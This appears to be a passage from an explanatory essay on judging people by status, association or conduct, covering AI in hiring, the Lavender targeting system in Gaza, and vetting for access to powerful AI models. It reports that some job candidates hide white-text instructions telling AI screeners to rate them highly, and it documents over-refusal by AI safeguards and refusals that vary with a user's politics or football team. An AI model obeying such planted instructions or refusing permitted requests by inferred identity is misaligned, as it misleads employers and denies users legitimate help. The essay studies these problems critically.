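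The employer could instead raise the pass mark. If candidates typically invent two skills, a mark of 90 keeps out everyone with six real skills or fewer. But a candidate with seven real skills now passes only if she lies too, which puts honest candidates at a disadvantage.

Hardt and colleagues assume that changing a person's features never changes whether they deserve to pass. This is true of an applicant who invents a skill, but not of one who learns it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask how to design a rule so that a person's best response is to improve. The employer in the example could award the points for using the skill in a short test.

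How easily a candidate can fake something doesn't depend neatly on whether it is status, association or conduct:

| Evidence | Cheapest way to fake it | How an employer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill listed on a CV | Write it down | Test it |
| Degree or licence | Forge a certificate | Ask the university or register |
| Referral | Persuade an acquaintance | Ask how they know the candidate's work |
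| Task done at home | Let an AI or a friend do it | Discuss the solution with the candidate |
| Task done under supervision | Hard to fake | Already checked |

A degree takes years to earn, but an employer can verify it in minutes, which gives credentials an advantage over a candidate's own account of her conduct. Economists have long argued that employers can use degrees to identify able people even if the course taught them nothing, provided that less able people find it harder to finish. But getting a degree is also harder for people with less money, so employers who rely on degrees are partly selecting people who could afford to study.

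### Applications written by AI

Writing a cover letter used to take effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became available, employers strongly preferred applicants who had tailored their letter to the job, and tailoring was a sign of ability. In the data, this preference disappeared afterwards. The paper also uses an economic model to simulate a market where letters no longer carry any information. In that simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

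Language models that screen CVs may favour applicants who use AI. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to prefer CVs they have written themselves, even when the quality is similar. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. A candidate can gain this advantage without inventing anything, by guessing which model the employer uses and writing the CV with it.

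Some candidates use white text on a white page to hide instructions to the screener, such as an order to rate them as exceptional. In a 2025 report in The New York Times, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup said it found hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI, while the software company Greenhouse put the share of CVs with such tricks at 1%. Software can easily remove white text, but a plausible false claim about a skill is much harder to detect.

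### The case against work samples

If written claims are weaker evidence, employers have more reason to watch people work. But work samples take up applicants' time. If 200 applicants each spend four hours on a task, they do 800 hours of unpaid work, about 20 working weeks, for one job. An applicant with two children and a night shift may not have four free hours, and someone applying to ten such employers needs a full working week. The test then partly selects for spare time, which is a circumstance, even though the employer believes it is judging conduct.

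Work samples also suit only some jobs. Sackett and colleagues point out that they don't work for entry-level posts where people learn the job after starting. A trainee electrician, for example, can't show how well she wires a house before she has learned to do it.

AI can now also do many work-sample tasks. *Designing AI-Resistant Technical Evaluations* (Hume, 2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, describes a take-home programming test that more than 1,000 candidates had completed. Within the same time limit, the company's model Claude Opus 4 beat most of them, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best. Hume replaced the test with puzzles unlike anything in the models' training data. This helped, but it made the test less like the job, and resemblance to the job is the main argument for using work samples.

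An employer could keep a work sample realistic by letting candidates use AI, since they will use it on the job. But if the AI alone produces an excellent answer, everyone's answer will be excellent and the scores will no longer separate the candidates. The employer would have to set tasks where people can still improve on the AI's answer, and revise them with each new model.

Supervised tests avoid the problem, but they and structured interviews take up staff time, so large employers screen CVs first. AI may make interviews cheaper. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still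 in the job after 30 days. The jobs were in customer service, where speaking well is part of the work, so the result may not hold for other jobs, and 30 days is a short time over which to measure retention. Applicants can also use AI to suggest answers during a remote interview.

For most jobs, the sensible compromise is a short task late in the process. If the employer asks only five finalists for four hours each, the total falls from 800 hours to 20, and the employer can afford to pay them and has time to watch them work. It still has to choose the five from the 200 applicants, probably from their CVs.

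## Lavender: inferring who belongs to an armed group

An employer who prefers graduates uses a status to guess how someone will work, but in the law of war, a person's status can itself make them a lawful target. An army may kill a sleeping enemy soldier who has never fired a shot, because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, but it may attack a civilian only because of what the civilian is doing. In 2024, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told reporters that their army had used a system called Lavender to predict which residents of Gaza belonged to armed groups, and had bombed people because of its scores.

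### Whom an army may attack

The status test applies to members of a state's armed forces, who are lawful targets whatever they are doing at the time. An army cook is as lawful a target as a tank commander. The exceptions are medical and religious staff and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

The conduct test applies to civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out three conditions on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An act has to meet all of them:

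- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- It causes this harm directly, in one step or as an integral part of a specific military operation.
- Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

The ICRC also counts preparing for the act and travelling to and from it. A farmer who fires a mortar at a patrol is therefore a lawful target while he sets it up, fires it and drives home, but not while picking olives the next morning. Selling bread to fighters does not make a baker a lawful target, because the harm it causes is too indirect.

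Fighters in armed groups such as Hamas don't fit either test well. They don't belong to a state's army, but if they counted as ordinary civilians, the enemy could attack them only while they were taking part in the fighting. Melzer's solution is the *continuous combat function*. Someone whose lasting role in a group is to prepare, carry out or command attacks counts as a member, and the enemy may attack him at any time until he leaves. Every Casualty's *Combatant status* compares this to belonging to a national army. Membership is a status, but a person acquires it through a pattern of conduct, so the group's accountant remains a civilian.

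This middle category is disputed. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's view with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which treats people as targets if they belong to a hostile armed group, formally or in practice, whatever their job. The American rule has the advantage of treating a guerrilla cook and an army cook alike. But membership of an armed group is often a matter of opinion, without the uniform and payroll number that identify an army cook, and a broad rule makes it easier to mistake a civilian for a member.

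In Gaza the choice affects many people, because Hamas ran the government and the police as well as a military wing. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it may target people identified as members of an organized armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and people who directly participate in hostilities. In this public statement, the IDF doesn't say whether a member must have a combat function to be targeted.

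### What the officers said, and the army's reply

Most of what the public knows about Lavender's use in the war comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that relies on the six officers' accounts. Fortune (2024) notes that the magazine shared these accounts with The Guardian, and Ynetnews cited The Guardian, so the later articles aren't independent confirmation.

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Four of the officers said it had marked some 37,000 people as militants, most of them supposedly junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

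One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the groups' military wings had no women. Other software reported when a marked man came home, and the air force bombed the house. Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under such a policy, many civilians would have died even if everyone on the list had been a militant.

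The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but the army supposedly approved automatic use of the lists after two weeks, and another officer said the army added tens of thousands of names even later. The figure of 37,000 is the peak number of people marked, not the number attacked.

The IDF denies the central claims. It calls Lavender a database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says an analyst has to examine each target independently, a second officer has to approve the identification, and a commander decides on the strike. In an earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

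That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool, first used in Gaza in 2021, that learned from lists of known militants and ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

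The lecture supports only the claim that such a tool existed. The lecturer stressed, as the IDF does, that people make the final decisions. The claim that officers barely checked the names still rests on anonymous sources. The IDF's written procedures don't disprove it, since the officers say practice differed from them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems.

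### Learning from a list of known militants

Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the lecture uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. Developers who use this method have a list of known militants but no list of confirmed civilians. They train a model to find what distinguishes the people on the list from the rest of the population, and the model gives a high score to anyone else who resembles those listed.

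The rest of the population includes undiscovered militants, so the model can't learn directly how likely someone is to be a militant. It learns how likely someone is to be on the list. If the list is a random selection of all militants, then among people with the same features

chance of being a militant = chance of being on the list / share of all militants on the list

Suppose 10% of the people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on a list of 6,000 known militants. If there are 30,000 militants in total, the list covers a fifth of them, and a person with this pattern has a 50% chance of being a militant. If there are 48,000, the list covers an eighth, and the chance is 80%. The army has to estimate the total before it can interpret the score.

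The list of known militants is unlikely to be a random sample. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, which was why it wanted the system. So the militants it already knew about were probably the more important ones, which is another case of selective labels. A missile commander's phone habits may be a poor guide to those of a junior guard.

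### Behaviour that civilians share

The best-known examples of suspicious features are being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. They come from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200 explained how to build a "target machine". Nobody has confirmed that Lavender used them, and Andersin (2025) notes in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that the system's exact inputs are unknown.

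In the fraud cases, agencies enforced rules about conduct using evidence about status. A system with these features would instead infer membership of an armed group, a status, from conduct and association. All three features are lawful, and many civilians have them. A chat group for the residents of one building may include a militant and fifty of his neighbours, just as the clients of a Dutch childminding agency had little in common beyond using it.

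Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from features that are only proxies. Even a uniform is a proxy, since a soldier is a target because he belongs to the army, whatever he wears. Uniforms work as a proxy because almost everyone who wears one is a soldier. When militants dress as civilians, their enemy can't use this proxy. An army can instead combine many weaker proxies, and the combination may be fairly reliable, but the army has to check how reliable it is.

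War also changes how well such features identify militants. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants, and that in peacetime 60% of them and 5% of everyone else change phones every few months. About 14% of the people who change phones that often are militants. Then bombing begins, families flee, and people lose phones or lend them to relatives. If 90% of militants and 40% of everyone else now change phones that often, only about 3% of the people who do are militants. A model trained on peacetime data would still give a change of phone its peacetime weight. It might also count a change of address as further evidence, even though both changes happened because the family fled.

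### Who counted as a member

One of +972 Magazine's sources had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, who do jobs such as firefighting and rescue. Under the ICRC's test, such workers are civilians unless they also have a combat function.

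The mistake would also affect people who never worked for the ministry. Rescue workers call hospitals, municipal offices and each other, so a model that has learned to treat this pattern as a sign of membership will also give high scores to ambulance drivers and municipal engineers. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that training labels with a similarly broad definition would put more civilians at risk.

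A broad definition can also make the test results look better. +972 Magazine reports that the sample showed 90% accuracy in identifying people's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says that the other 10% did not belong to Hamas's military wing, which is a narrower standard. The share of affiliated people who were policemen or clerks with no role in combat is unknown. If it were a fifth, for example, and 90% of the 37,000 were affiliated with Hamas, then about 10,400 people on the list, or 28%, would not have been lawful targets under the ICRC's test.

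Without changing the definition, the army could also lengthen the list by lowering the score needed to be on it. The senior officer said that this happened on days when targets ran out, and that the total depended on "where you set the bar". Lowering the bar adds people for whom the evidence is weaker. For example, if the system correctly classifies 95% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people and 84% of the next 17,000, it correctly classifies about 90% of the whole list, but someone near the bottom has at least a 16% chance of being there by mistake.

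### What a 10% error rate would mean

"Wrong in 10% of cases" could mean either the share of marked people who are not militants (the false discovery rate) or the share of non-militants whom the system marks (the false positive rate). The table again assumes 30,000 militants, all of them men, and about 550,000 adult men in Gaza.

| Meaning of 10% | Calculation | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
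| Share of the list that is wrong | 10% of 37,000 | 3,700 |
| Share of all non-militants marked | 10% of 2,270,000 | 227,000 |
| Share of non-militant adult men marked | 10% of 520,000 | 52,000 |

The reported figure must be the first kind, because the sample consisted of people the system had already selected. The other two readings would also imply that more people were wrongly listed than were on the list at all. With 3,700 mistakes, the false positive rate across the population is only 0.16%, even though one in ten marked people is a civilian.

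Legal writing sometimes confuses these measures. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of non-targets that a system marks, but in some of the article's examples the phrase means the share of marked people who are not targets. A commander who was promised a 1% rate in the first sense but understood it in the second could expect 370 mistakes on a list of 37,000 and get more than 20,000.

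The 10% is uncertain even in the first sense. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number of mistakes could be anywhere between about 2,500 and 5,000. The intelligence staff who checked the sample may also have relied on some of the same data as the system and so repeated its errors.

The figure also does not necessarily cover cases where the system was right about a man but the army attacked someone else. The senior officer said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

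The brief human check would have caught few of these errors, because a man marked by mistake would always pass it. If 100 of 1,000 marked people were civilians and 20 of those civilians were women, rejecting the women would leave 80 civilians among 980 people, or about 8%.

### Checking each stage

The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage at which a mistake can lead to an attack on a civilian, including the design of the system. The table applies Wolf's stages to the problems described above.

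| Stage | Possible mistake | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Treating every Hamas employee as a fighter | Define membership by combat role before labelling any data |
| Choice of method | Using a fast system that errs more than analysts do | Test both on the same people |
| Choice of features and cut-off | Relying on peacetime phone habits in wartime | Measure the errors again when conditions or the cut-off change |
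| Classification | Approving a civilian because he is male | Look for evidence of a combat role that the system did not use |
| Identification and location | Bombing the son who has his father's phone | Confirm who is carrying the phone and who is in the house |

Care at one stage can't make up for carelessness at another. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building. Nobody had decided that the embassy was a lawful target, so better legal advice about embassies would not have prevented the attack.

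Under the "feasible" standard, an army may weigh the burden of a check against the civilian lives it would save. In Wolf's view, halving the errors matters more when a system is often wrong. Per 1,000 people marked, cutting the share of mistakes from 20% to 10% spares 100 civilians, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% spares five. One of the anonymous officers defended the quick checks on similar grounds, saying a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time.

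That defence is weak if Lavender's errors were as common as reported. Working ten hours a day, 100 analysts could spend an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 37 days. Some militants would have moved in the meantime, but the army could have started with the most dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an army can't use a fast system to shorten the time for checks and then cite the lack of time as an excuse for skipping them.

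Other lawyers focus on the people and institutions around the system. Andersin wants commanders to understand the technology better and take enough time to verify its recommendations. El Johari, in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, supports repeating the legal review throughout a system's life, because a system that learns may behave differently after its first approval.

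### Should a score ever be a basis for attack?

Some critics think better checks aren't enough. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states adopt rules that guarantee human control and reliable data. Beyond Israel, it cites reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven system, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls for a halt to AI target recommendations and objects to "systematic social labelling for the purposes of violence".

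Human Rights Watch argues that rating a whole population conflicts with the burden of proof, because the law presumes a person is a civilian and the system treats everyone as a possible militant from the start. This criticism is fair when a score triggers an attack. It is less convincing when an analyst uses the score to decide which files to read, since the analyst can still presume each person is a civilian until the evidence shows otherwise.

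Supporters of such systems can reply that people make mistakes too. The senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a system must make more errors than people, and if one made fewer, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But nobody has published a comparison of Lavender with analysts working without it. Guyot and Moyes argue that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm to civilians in real conflicts, where they say AI has so far led to more attacks and little human scrutiny.

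A high Lavender score may be based only on signs that someone lives near militants and talks to them, with no evidence of a combat role. This is a better objection than that the score is only a probability, since a soldier who fires at a man in enemy uniform also acts on a probability, though usually a much higher one. A man in Gaza who is wrongly listed also can't correct the mistake, as a Dutch student could at least try to do in court, because he would not know that he was on a list.

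The IDF officially accepts part of this objection, since it says that a person's inclusion in Lavender can't be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. How much that rule protects people depends on how independently the analysts work. People tend to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and an analyst who sees a rating of 92 may read an ambiguous file as proof. An army could test for this in an exercise by giving analysts the files of known civilians with false high scores attached. If the analysts approved many of these civilians as targets, their review would be adding little to the score.

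## Access to AI models: judging the request or the person who makes it

Officers who used Lavender wanted to know a man's role so they could decide whether to attack him. AI companies have begun to check people's roles to decide who may use a powerful model for dangerous work. A tester hired by a bank to break into its vault and a burglar may ask the same question about the lock. The tester has the bank's permission to act on the answer, but the question doesn't show that.

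### What the request can't show

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for the same *exploit*, code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. 990 of them are security testers and 10 are criminals. A rule based only on the request must treat them all alike. If the model refuses, 990 testers can't do their work, and if it answers, 10 criminals get the code. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the requests are identical. Real requests vary more, and some criminals reveal their intent, but a careful criminal can copy the way testers write.

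Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. If *p* is the share of criminals among the people asking, a company that weighs harm against benefit should refuse when

*p* × harm from helping a criminal > (1 − *p*) × benefit from helping anyone else

If 1% of the people making a request are criminals, refusing everyone is better only if the harm from helping one criminal is more than 99 times the benefit of helping one legitimate user. That can easily be true of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology queries when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Legitimate research can involve pathogens and toxins. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril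 came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

Checking who is asking changes *p*. Suppose a vetting scheme admits 80% of the testers and 5% of the criminals. On average it admits 792 testers and 0.5 criminals, so the harm would have to be about 1,600 times the benefit to justify refusing the admitted group. The company can answer this group and refuse everyone else. It still wrongly refuses 198 testers, far fewer than the 990 it would wrongly refuse if it turned everyone away.

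### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Any paying customer can use Fable. Classifiers check requests and output, and when one detects a risky subject, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the substitute is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology in most applications. Mythos has looser safeguards for people Anthropic has vetted, through one program for security work and another for the life sciences.

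OpenAI's cybersecurity program is now called Daybreak. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The table combines its two tiers, as OpenAI describes them, with the three in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
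| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized tests of power grids, flight systems and the like | Organizations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, reviewing code, checking fixes | Organizations and adults |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized tests, controlled research on flaws | Organizations, with a few exceptions |

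OpenAI asks for more vetting as its models become more capable. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests from Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does this only for Red users. Anthropic bans some conduct in every tier, even for penetration testers with credentials. This includes extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

For a test to be legitimate, several things have to be true, and the companies check some of them much more closely than others:

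| What has to be true | How the companies check |
|---|---|
| The applicant is who she says she is | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie; registration details for a business |
| She does security work | A description; for Red Team Access, evidence such as professional certificates or a past test report |
| She is the person using the account | Strong login methods, such as a physical security key |
| The system's owner has agreed to this test | Mostly the applicant's word |

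The last condition, authorization, separates a tester from an intruder. OpenAI's policy defines abuse partly as acting "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't ask to see each approval. This is understandable, since a busy testing firm may have hundreds of clients, but it means that the companies verify a person's lasting role and largely trust that person about whether each act is authorized. Anthropic therefore requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

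### How often the safeguards block the wrong people

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It gave no separate figure for harmless requests, but they could make up a very high share of the triggers. If 4% of a million sessions triggered a safeguard and one session in 1,000 involved an attacker, at least 39,000 of the 40,000 triggers would have affected people who meant no harm.

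Anthropic would not count all 39,000 as mistakes. Its classifiers are trained to detect subjects, such as virology, and it counts a false positive when a classifier flags a subject outside its scope. If a vaccine researcher's question about a virus goes to the weaker model, that counts as a correct detection, although she is the kind of person the company would like to help. Anthropic also deliberately blocks requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

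In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helps people with health questions or homework. Professional research requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a 60% reduction for cybersecurity, in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions per session. These are different measures. If 80 of 100 interventions were mistaken and the company eliminated 60 of those 80, interventions would fall by 60% but false positives by 75%. Part of the improvement also came from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets Fable users look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them.

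None of these figures gives the share of legitimate users whom the safeguards block, and OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak give no error rates. Individual complaints give examples of wrong blocks. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a user's question to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of some code. The tool blocked the question as "violative cyber content" and suggested applying for verification.

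Users can object to a block if they can see it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 originally restricted some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that these restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and made the restrictions visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

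### Nationality and ownership

Governments and companies also restrict access by statuses unrelated to a person's work. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included its own foreign employees. The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a *jailbreak*, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and argued that this one revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find.

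The order targeted foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (eWeek, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). The government then let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which at least selects users by something closer to their work (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

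If the concern was a jailbreak, nationality was a poor criterion, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. The government could argue that it mainly fears foreign states and can more easily prosecute an American who misuses the model, but that is a reason for more caution with some foreign users, hardly for locking out a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order easier to follow and let Americans keep their access, but they would require collecting everyone's passport details.

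Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any organization that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, no matter where the organization operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that governments in these places can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the employees would prefer. The company also fears *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output.

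Anthropic's ownership rule is an association criterion, since it concerns who could put pressure on the customer. It makes more sense than judging employees by their nationality, because an owner can give a subsidiary orders. But it still excludes subsidiaries that have done nothing wrong, and indirect ownership can be hard to assess. Suppose a Chinese company owns 70% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives 42%, yet the Chinese company can outvote the other owners at each step. Anthropic would probably exclude the Berlin firm, since the rule covers control as well as majority ownership.

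Vetting can also take an organization's associations into account. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes an organization's customers and the laws it operates under among the reasons for refusing it. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that work mainly for armies, intelligence services or the police, because such firms might pass the capabilities on.

### Refusals that varied with the user's football team

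In all these cases somebody decided to take status into account. A model can also treat users differently because of who they seem to be, without anyone having planned it. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write five short self-introductions for each kind of user, such as women, teenagers, conservatives or fans of a particular American football team. Each test conversation began with one of these introductions, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. Some requests were political, such as one to defend gun control. Others asked for what the researchers call censored information, such as how people cheat in exams. The researchers sent more than 225,000 requests and used a newer model, GPT-4o, to classify each response as an answer or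 a refusal. A polite change of subject counted as a refusal.

The clearest effect concerned politics. The model refused to argue for a position much more often when the user seemed likely to disagree with it:

| Stated politics of the user | Refused conservative requests | Refused liberal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% |

A liberal student who wanted to practise arguing a conservative position would therefore have been more likely to be refused than a conservative who already held it. Users' stated politics did not significantly affect how often the model refused requests for censored information, but other traits did. The model refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It refused users aged 55 to 64 least often, while refusal rates for teenagers and people aged 35 to 44 did not differ significantly.

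Football mattered too. The model refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5 percentage points for censored information, 7 for conservative requests and 10 for liberal ones. To see whether the model was treating fandom as a sign of politics, Li and colleagues compared the pattern of refusals for each persona, request by request, with the patterns for openly political users:

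guardrail conservatism = correlation with refusals to conservatives − correlation with refusals to liberals

Teams with more Republican fans in real life scored higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.42, so a team could act as a moderate proxy for political views. Cuban Americans lean Republican more than other Latinos, and the Cuban-American persona also scored higher, at −0.05 compared with −0.21 to −0.28 for the other Latino personas. However, politics doesn't explain why Chargers fans fared worst with every kind of request.

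The figures overstate what an ordinary user would have noticed. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some of 22 trial personas and answered for others, whereas most everyday requests get an answer whoever asks. The personas also introduced themselves with five-sentence biographies, which few people do. These introductions differed in more than the trait under study. For example, those for women mentioned their sex, but those for men did not.

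The results on censored information are the weakest. Refusals of requests for censored information differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, so some of the gaps by age, sex and ethnicity may come from the particular biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote. Refusals of political requests did not vary in this way, so the political findings are more reliable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined a subtler signal, the user's name. Across millions of real requests, the company used GPT-4o to compare responses to the same request from users with different names, and found no difference in overall quality between names that suggested different sexes or ethnic groups. In about 0.1% of cases, the responses differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype, and the rate reached about 1% in some areas on older models. Requests to write a story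 produced the most such differences.

These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, who counted refusals of borderline requests, while OpenAI looked for stereotypes in answers to typical ones. OpenAI's figure for ethnicity is less certain than its figure for gender, because GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for ethnic ones. GPT-4o also identified fewer ethnic stereotypes, and may have missed some. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 stereotyped answers in every 100 million.

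Both studies show that a user's identity can affect what a model does, but they tested models that are now old, so they don't show how large the effect is today. The hiring audits described earlier found that a bias can even reverse between model generations. A company could repeat the refusal test cheaply. Li and colleagues spent about $1,400 on theirs, and detecting a gap of five percentage points around a refusal rate of 50% takes only about 1,600 requests for each group.

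### Verified, claimed and inferred

Evidence of a user's role or identity may come from a check, the user's own statement, or the system's guess. How much it should affect an answer depends on how much more common it is among legitimate users than among others.

The hypothetical vetting scheme above admitted 80% of testers and 5% of criminals, so passing it multiplies the odds that a user is legitimate by 80/5, or 16. A verified role can therefore justify help with dangerous work, but the help should cover only the work that somebody checked. Anthropic's cybersecurity program, for example, leaves biology safeguards in place. A tester's role can also end when she changes jobs, so the organization then has to remove her access.

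A *claimed role* is easy to state and may be false. If criminals call themselves testers as often as real testers do, the claim is no evidence that a user is a tester. It can still be a good reason to answer differently when a liar would gain little. If a user says she is a nurse and asks for the maximum dose of a common painkiller, the model can reply in clinical terms, since the dose is printed on the packet. The model should not give her instructions for growing a pathogen based on the same claim.

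An *inferred identity* is usually the weakest basis for a refusal, because the user may not know that the system has made a guess and so can't correct it. A guess that someone is a beginner can reasonably lead to simpler language, which she can ask the model to change. Neither that guess nor one about her politics should decide whether she gets an answer.

Age is a harder case, because treating a child as an adult can do harm. A company could estimate age from behaviour, such as the subjects a user raises and the times she is online. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 users are minors, and that the system recognizes 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It will flag 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults, so a third of the flagged users will be adults. That may be acceptable if the only result is a more cautious chatbot and adults can easily correct the mistake. But correcting it usually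 requires proof of age, so an adult who writes like a teenager may have to provide an identity document when other adults do not. For Daybreak, where mistakes could be more dangerous, OpenAI relies on its identity check to exclude applicants under 18.

### Objections to vetting

Vetting favours large institutions. An in-house team that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access needs proof of a security program, such as a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for finding flaws) that has run for at least a year. Smaller testing firms have a separate route, but they need at least two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, which a new firm may not have. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions with service agreements, although OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause some researchers "high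 friction".

There are good reasons for some of this. An institution can supervise its staff and has a reputation and contracts to lose, while an individual with a forged certificate can disappear. Large firms can also pass on the benefits. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents partners such as Accenture, IBM and PwC, which use the models to protect their clients. A small hospital might get better protection this way than by applying for access itself, if it can afford the consultants.

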